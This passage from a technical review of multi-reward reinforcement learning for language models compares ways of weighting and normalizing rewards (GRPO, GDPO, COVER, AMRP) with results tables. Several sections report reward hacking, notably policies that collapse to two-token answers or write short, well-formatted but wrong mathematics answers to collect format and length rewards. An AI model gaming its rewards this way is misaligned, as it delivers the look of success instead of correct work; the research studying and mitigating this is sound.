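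But dropout doesn't change the criteria's relative weights when averaged over many steps. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO's normalization is applied, the expected policy update changes only in size. A conciseness criterion that the others outweigh in the full rubric will still be outweighed on average, and a quality the rubric doesn't list still adds nothing to the reward. When Xia and colleagues compared the methods, normalizing dimensions beat the better dropout setting by 2.9 points on Arena-Hard but by only 0.1 on HealthBench. They suggest combining the two methods but haven't tested this.

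Reweighting changes the average balance between criteria, so it could protect a neglected one, but it could also favor the wrong one. Yang and colleagues suspect that weighting criteria by how much answers differ on them puts more pressure on the ones the policy is learning to exploit. If none of the sampled answers meets a criterion, no weight can help, because a score that doesn't vary has no covariance with anything.

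*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) instead shifts weight toward the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, with limits that keep an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one of the same kind. Fan and Yoon also note that changing weights cannot fix a vaguely worded criterion. If a criterion says that the answer "considers the patient's location", an answer that merely mentions regional differences can earn the points at any weight. Their method therefore also rewrites criteria during training, in this case to require that the answer ask where the patient lives.

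## Accuracy, brevity and clarity rewards computed by rule

Even a well-worded rubric criterion needs a judge, but a program can score some qualities by rule. Rule-based rewards largely avoid noisy labels and the halo effect, so any remaining cross-talk must come from the rules themselves, the way training combines the scores, or the policy.

### Three rules for a mathematics answer

Lu and Jiang trained small language models on competition mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500. Each answer received three rewards, each either 0 or 1. The accuracy reward requires the final answer, which the model must put in a box, to match the reference. The clarity reward requires a boxed answer and some sign of step-by-step structure, such as two bullet points or the words "first" and "then". The conciseness reward requires the answer to be shorter than the average answer so far in training.

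To see what each rule does by itself, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on one reward at a time. The table gives final scores, averaged over three seeds.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

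Training on accuracy alone also made nearly all the answers clear and halved their length. Accuracy and clarity both require a boxed answer, which probably explains part of this. The conciseness rule sets no lower limit on length, because the average falls as answers get shorter, and the policy ended up writing two-token answers.

With all three rewards, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and then fell by 0.141. When accuracy was the only reward, it fell by 0.059, so most of the decline came from training on the three rewards together.

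### Nine ways to combine the rewards

A different method of combining the rewards might have avoided the decline, so Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods. Five combine the scores, for example with equal weights, with a Lagrangian constraint, or by concentrating on the part furthest from its best value. The other four compute a separate parameter update for each reward and then combine the updates.

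A part is counted as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another part improves. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods caused interference in accuracy, and the ninth, PAMA, never learned the task. An instruction-tuned version of that model started with an accuracy of 0.48 and ended between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except PAMA, which hardly changed it. On Qwen3-1.7B, seven of the nine methods improved all three parts. Only equal weights caused interference there, and PAMA again failed to learn.

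These runs used an algorithm without clipping, but the same difference between models appeared under GRPO. It also appeared in larger models, where the researchers tested only equal weights and one adaptive method. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

Qwen3-8B's answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while the other large models' answers shrank to about 100. On Qwen3-1.7B, the one run with interference also produced very short answers, of about 210 tokens. Accuracy may therefore fall when answers become too short to include the necessary working. This does not explain why the same rewards shorten some models' answers so much more than others'.

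### Gradients that didn't conflict

Researchers usually attribute interference between tasks trained in one network to conflicting gradients. A reward's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict if the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that a small step along either one lowers the other reward.

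Lu and Jiang measured these cosines throughout training on three models. They were mostly positive or zero and moved toward zero over time. MGDA, which looks for an update that improves every part, lost the most accuracy of any method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a drop of 0.42 from its peak.

The covariance law, which covers only one small step, didn't predict the fall in accuracy either. Accuracy's covariance with the total reward was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts.

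Questions that are too hard for the policy could be part of the explanation, although the study didn't test this. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, accuracy doesn't vary, so its covariance with the total is zero. The answers still differ in length, and training favors the shorter ones. The policy uses the same parameters for every question, so this shift toward brevity could spread to questions it would otherwise get right.

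To explain the difference between models, Lu and Jiang turn to the geometry of the training problem. Let V(θ) be the average combined score of a policy with parameters θ, and V* the best achievable score. They derive conditions under which

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(V^* - V(\theta)\big).$$

If μ is positive, the gradient can't vanish until the policy reaches the best score, so training doesn't get stuck. If μ is very small or negative, training may stall at a policy that scores well on the easy rewards and poorly on the hard one. In the paper's formula, μ is small when the model gives little probability to the best answer, when that answer has a low combined score, or when its tokens' contributions to the gradient cancel out.

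This account fits the results but is untested, because some terms in μ take too much computation to calculate for a modern language model. Even a large μ guarantees only that the total reward improves, and the total can rise while accuracy falls.

### A controller for the weights

Lu and Jiang also built a method called COVER, which raises a reward's weight when training seems to be neglecting that reward. After each batch of answers, it estimates the covariance between each reward and the push that training gives to each answer, and keeps a running average c̄. If the average is below a target c*, COVER increases the weight λ:

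$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\,\exp\big(\eta_\lambda\,\max(0,\; c^* - \bar c)\big).$$

Here η_λ sets how fast the weight can grow. The next table shows how the accuracy target affected Qwen2.5-1.5B. Setting the target to zero is the same as weighting the rewards equally.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
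| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

The highest target cut the drop in accuracy by about a third but lowered the conciseness score from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER therefore moved the policy to a different trade-off instead of improving every part.

The running average usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the targets that were set at 0.20 or higher. In those runs, COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, so it worked more like a fixed schedule than a controller that responds to problems. The timing of the weight changes may still matter, because in an instruction-following experiment COVER scored 0.714 for following constraints, while weights fixed at COVER's averages scored 0.676. But the fixed weights scored higher on helpfulness, which that experiment measured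 by word count.

COVER can't reverse a sudden collapse. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarize news, its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER. The weight on coverage reached 68% of the total, but only after the collapse. Under GRPO, COVER did no better than equal weights on any of the three small models. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but higher targets gave unreliable results.

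### Normalizing each reward before adding

GDPO, which Nvidia researchers introduced in January 2026, normalizes each reward before adding them, whereas GRPO normalizes only the total. To see what GRPO loses, suppose the policy writes two answers to a question, and each answer gets two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the first answer gets 0 on both and the second gets 1 on only one of them, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts their average, 0.5, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.707. The results, −0.707 and +0.707, are the advantages, which determine how strongly training discourages or encourages each answer.

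If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are again −0.707 and +0.707. Training therefore encourages the second answer no more for earning both rewards than for earning only one.

GDPO distinguishes the two cases. With equal weights, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.707 and +0.707, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.414 and +1.414. GDPO then normalizes the weighted sums again across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

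Normalizing each reward separately doesn't help if two rewards trade off exactly. Suppose one answer is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong. Both totals are 1, so GRPO gives both answers an advantage of zero. Under GDPO with equal weights, each answer gets +0.707 for one reward and −0.707 for the other, which also sum to zero. *GDPO* presents a similar three-answer example as a case where the method preserves the difference between answers, but the normalized scores cancel there too.

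In the paper's experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted replies was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The model trained with GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation never learned the format. The division probably matters because it enlarges the update from groups of answers that differ only in format.

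Gains elsewhere have been less consistent. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four coding models on seven rewards. For three of them, the average score on programming tests with GDPO was within 0.2 percentage points of the score with GRPO. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. Several of the rewards build on each other, since code must compile before it can pass a test, so GDPO may have had less conflict to resolve.

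### When changing the weight hardly matters

*GDPO* also tests how well weights control a hard reward and an easy one. The researchers trained models with one reward for correct mathematics answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both algorithms. Correctness dipped during this time and later recovered better under GDPO.

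The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and lower weights on length. With length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model followed the length limit clearly less closely only when the weight was 0.25.

One reason is that a policy can meet a generous limit almost every time. A smaller weight may then delay the moment when it does so without changing where it ends up. GRPO can also cancel the weight completely. If every answer to a question is wrong, the totals differ only through the length reward ℓ and its weight w, and the advantage is

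$$\frac{w\ell - w\bar\ell}{w\,\mathrm{sd}(\ell)} = \frac{\ell-\bar\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell)}.$$

The length reward then has its full effect at any positive weight. GDPO applies the weights after normalizing, so they don't cancel, but moderate changes to them also had little effect in the experiment.

Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME:

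| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The covariance law shows why this protects accuracy. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the conditional reward is aℓ, and

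$$\mathrm{Cov}(a\ell,\, a) = \mathbb{E}[a\ell]\,\big(1-\mathbb{E}[a]\big) \ge 0.$$

A small step on the conditional reward therefore can't lower accuracy on that question. In the first section's example of four answers, the correct ones were long, so rewarding brevity lowered accuracy by 0.15 per unit of step size. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers raises accuracy by 0.05 but lowers average brevity by 0.025, because all the reward goes to the two longest answers.

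The conditional reward thus removes the harmful cross-talk by making the length reward partly a second reward for accuracy, which explains why more answers went over the limit. The effect of the length reward's weight also became more predictable, with the share of over-long answers rising steadily as the weight was lowered from 1 to 0.25. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small training runs, also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness.

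### Short, well-formatted and wrong

Yuan, Fan and colleagues described a more severe failure in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on 10,000 mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. The format reward requires a block of reasoning followed by a block with the answer. The length reward is full up to 2,800 tokens and falls to zero at 3,000, where the program cuts the response off.

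Between steps 35 and 40 of training with GRPO, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards.

Each rule measured what the researchers intended, so they attribute the failure to adding the scores, which lets very different answers earn the same total. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in training models to play characters. Once most answers are short and wrong, few correct ones remain for training to reinforce.

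The format and length rewards also overlap. An answer that reaches the 3,000-token cut-off loses the length reward and usually fails the format rule too, because it never closes its final block. Finishing early earns both rewards, so weighting them equally in effect counts early finishing twice.

To counter this, Yuan and colleagues' method, AMRP, adjusts the weights during training. It gives a reward more weight if its average is lower than the others', if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving. The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests and average format and length scores, all out of 100.

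| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.4 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 72.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 84.6 | 53.0 | 20.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 86.4 | 56.6 | 20.0 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 86.6 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP restored accuracy but lost much of the gain in format and length. The unweighted average of the three scores was therefore lower with AMRP (66.8) than with equal weights (75.4). AMRP is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two parts, which is surely true in mathematics, but equal weights treat all three as equally important. Doubling the fixed weight on accuracy relative to the other two rewards helped accuracy less than AMRP did, raising the average from 37.5 to 45.9, still below the original model's 55.9.

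The table also suggests that adding the scores doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. A model trained on the same sum with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be, lost little accuracy. Its format also improved much less, so it may have changed less from the original model. GDPO kept most of the accuracy and most of the gain in format and length. These are single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

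In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as the rewards. Changing the weights matters much less when rewards are highly correlated, as these scores were, and AMRP raised their average only from 78.9 to 79.5.

### Less weight on what the model has mastered

GDPO can overemphasize an easy reward because it divides by that reward's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 answers meet a length limit, the other answer's reward is almost four standard deviations below average, so training strongly discourages that answer even though the policy already meets the limit almost every time.

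Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. If s is the average as a fraction of the possible range, the new weight is

$$\tilde w = w\,(1-s)^{\gamma}.$$

With γ at 0.75, a reward at 95% of its maximum keeps about 11% of its weight, and one at 40% keeps about 68%. The test used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for accuracy and length. The length reward was at its maximum up to 1,024 tokens and zero beyond 2,048. The first column of figures averages four mathematics tests, including AIME.

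| Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| Reduced weight on mastered rewards | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

The new method and GRPO produced answers of nearly the same average length, but their accuracy differed by almost 17 points. Much of GRPO's accuracy loss was therefore not needed to shorten the answers. But the average doesn't show the large loss on the hardest problems, where accuracy fell from 50.0% to 28.3% even with the new method. Those problems may need longer solutions than the length reward allows, and changing the reward weights can't remove that conflict.

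The rule also assumes that a low score leaves room for improvement. As Wang and colleagues point out, a reward can be far below its maximum because the policy can't raise it any further, and the method will then keep giving it weight.
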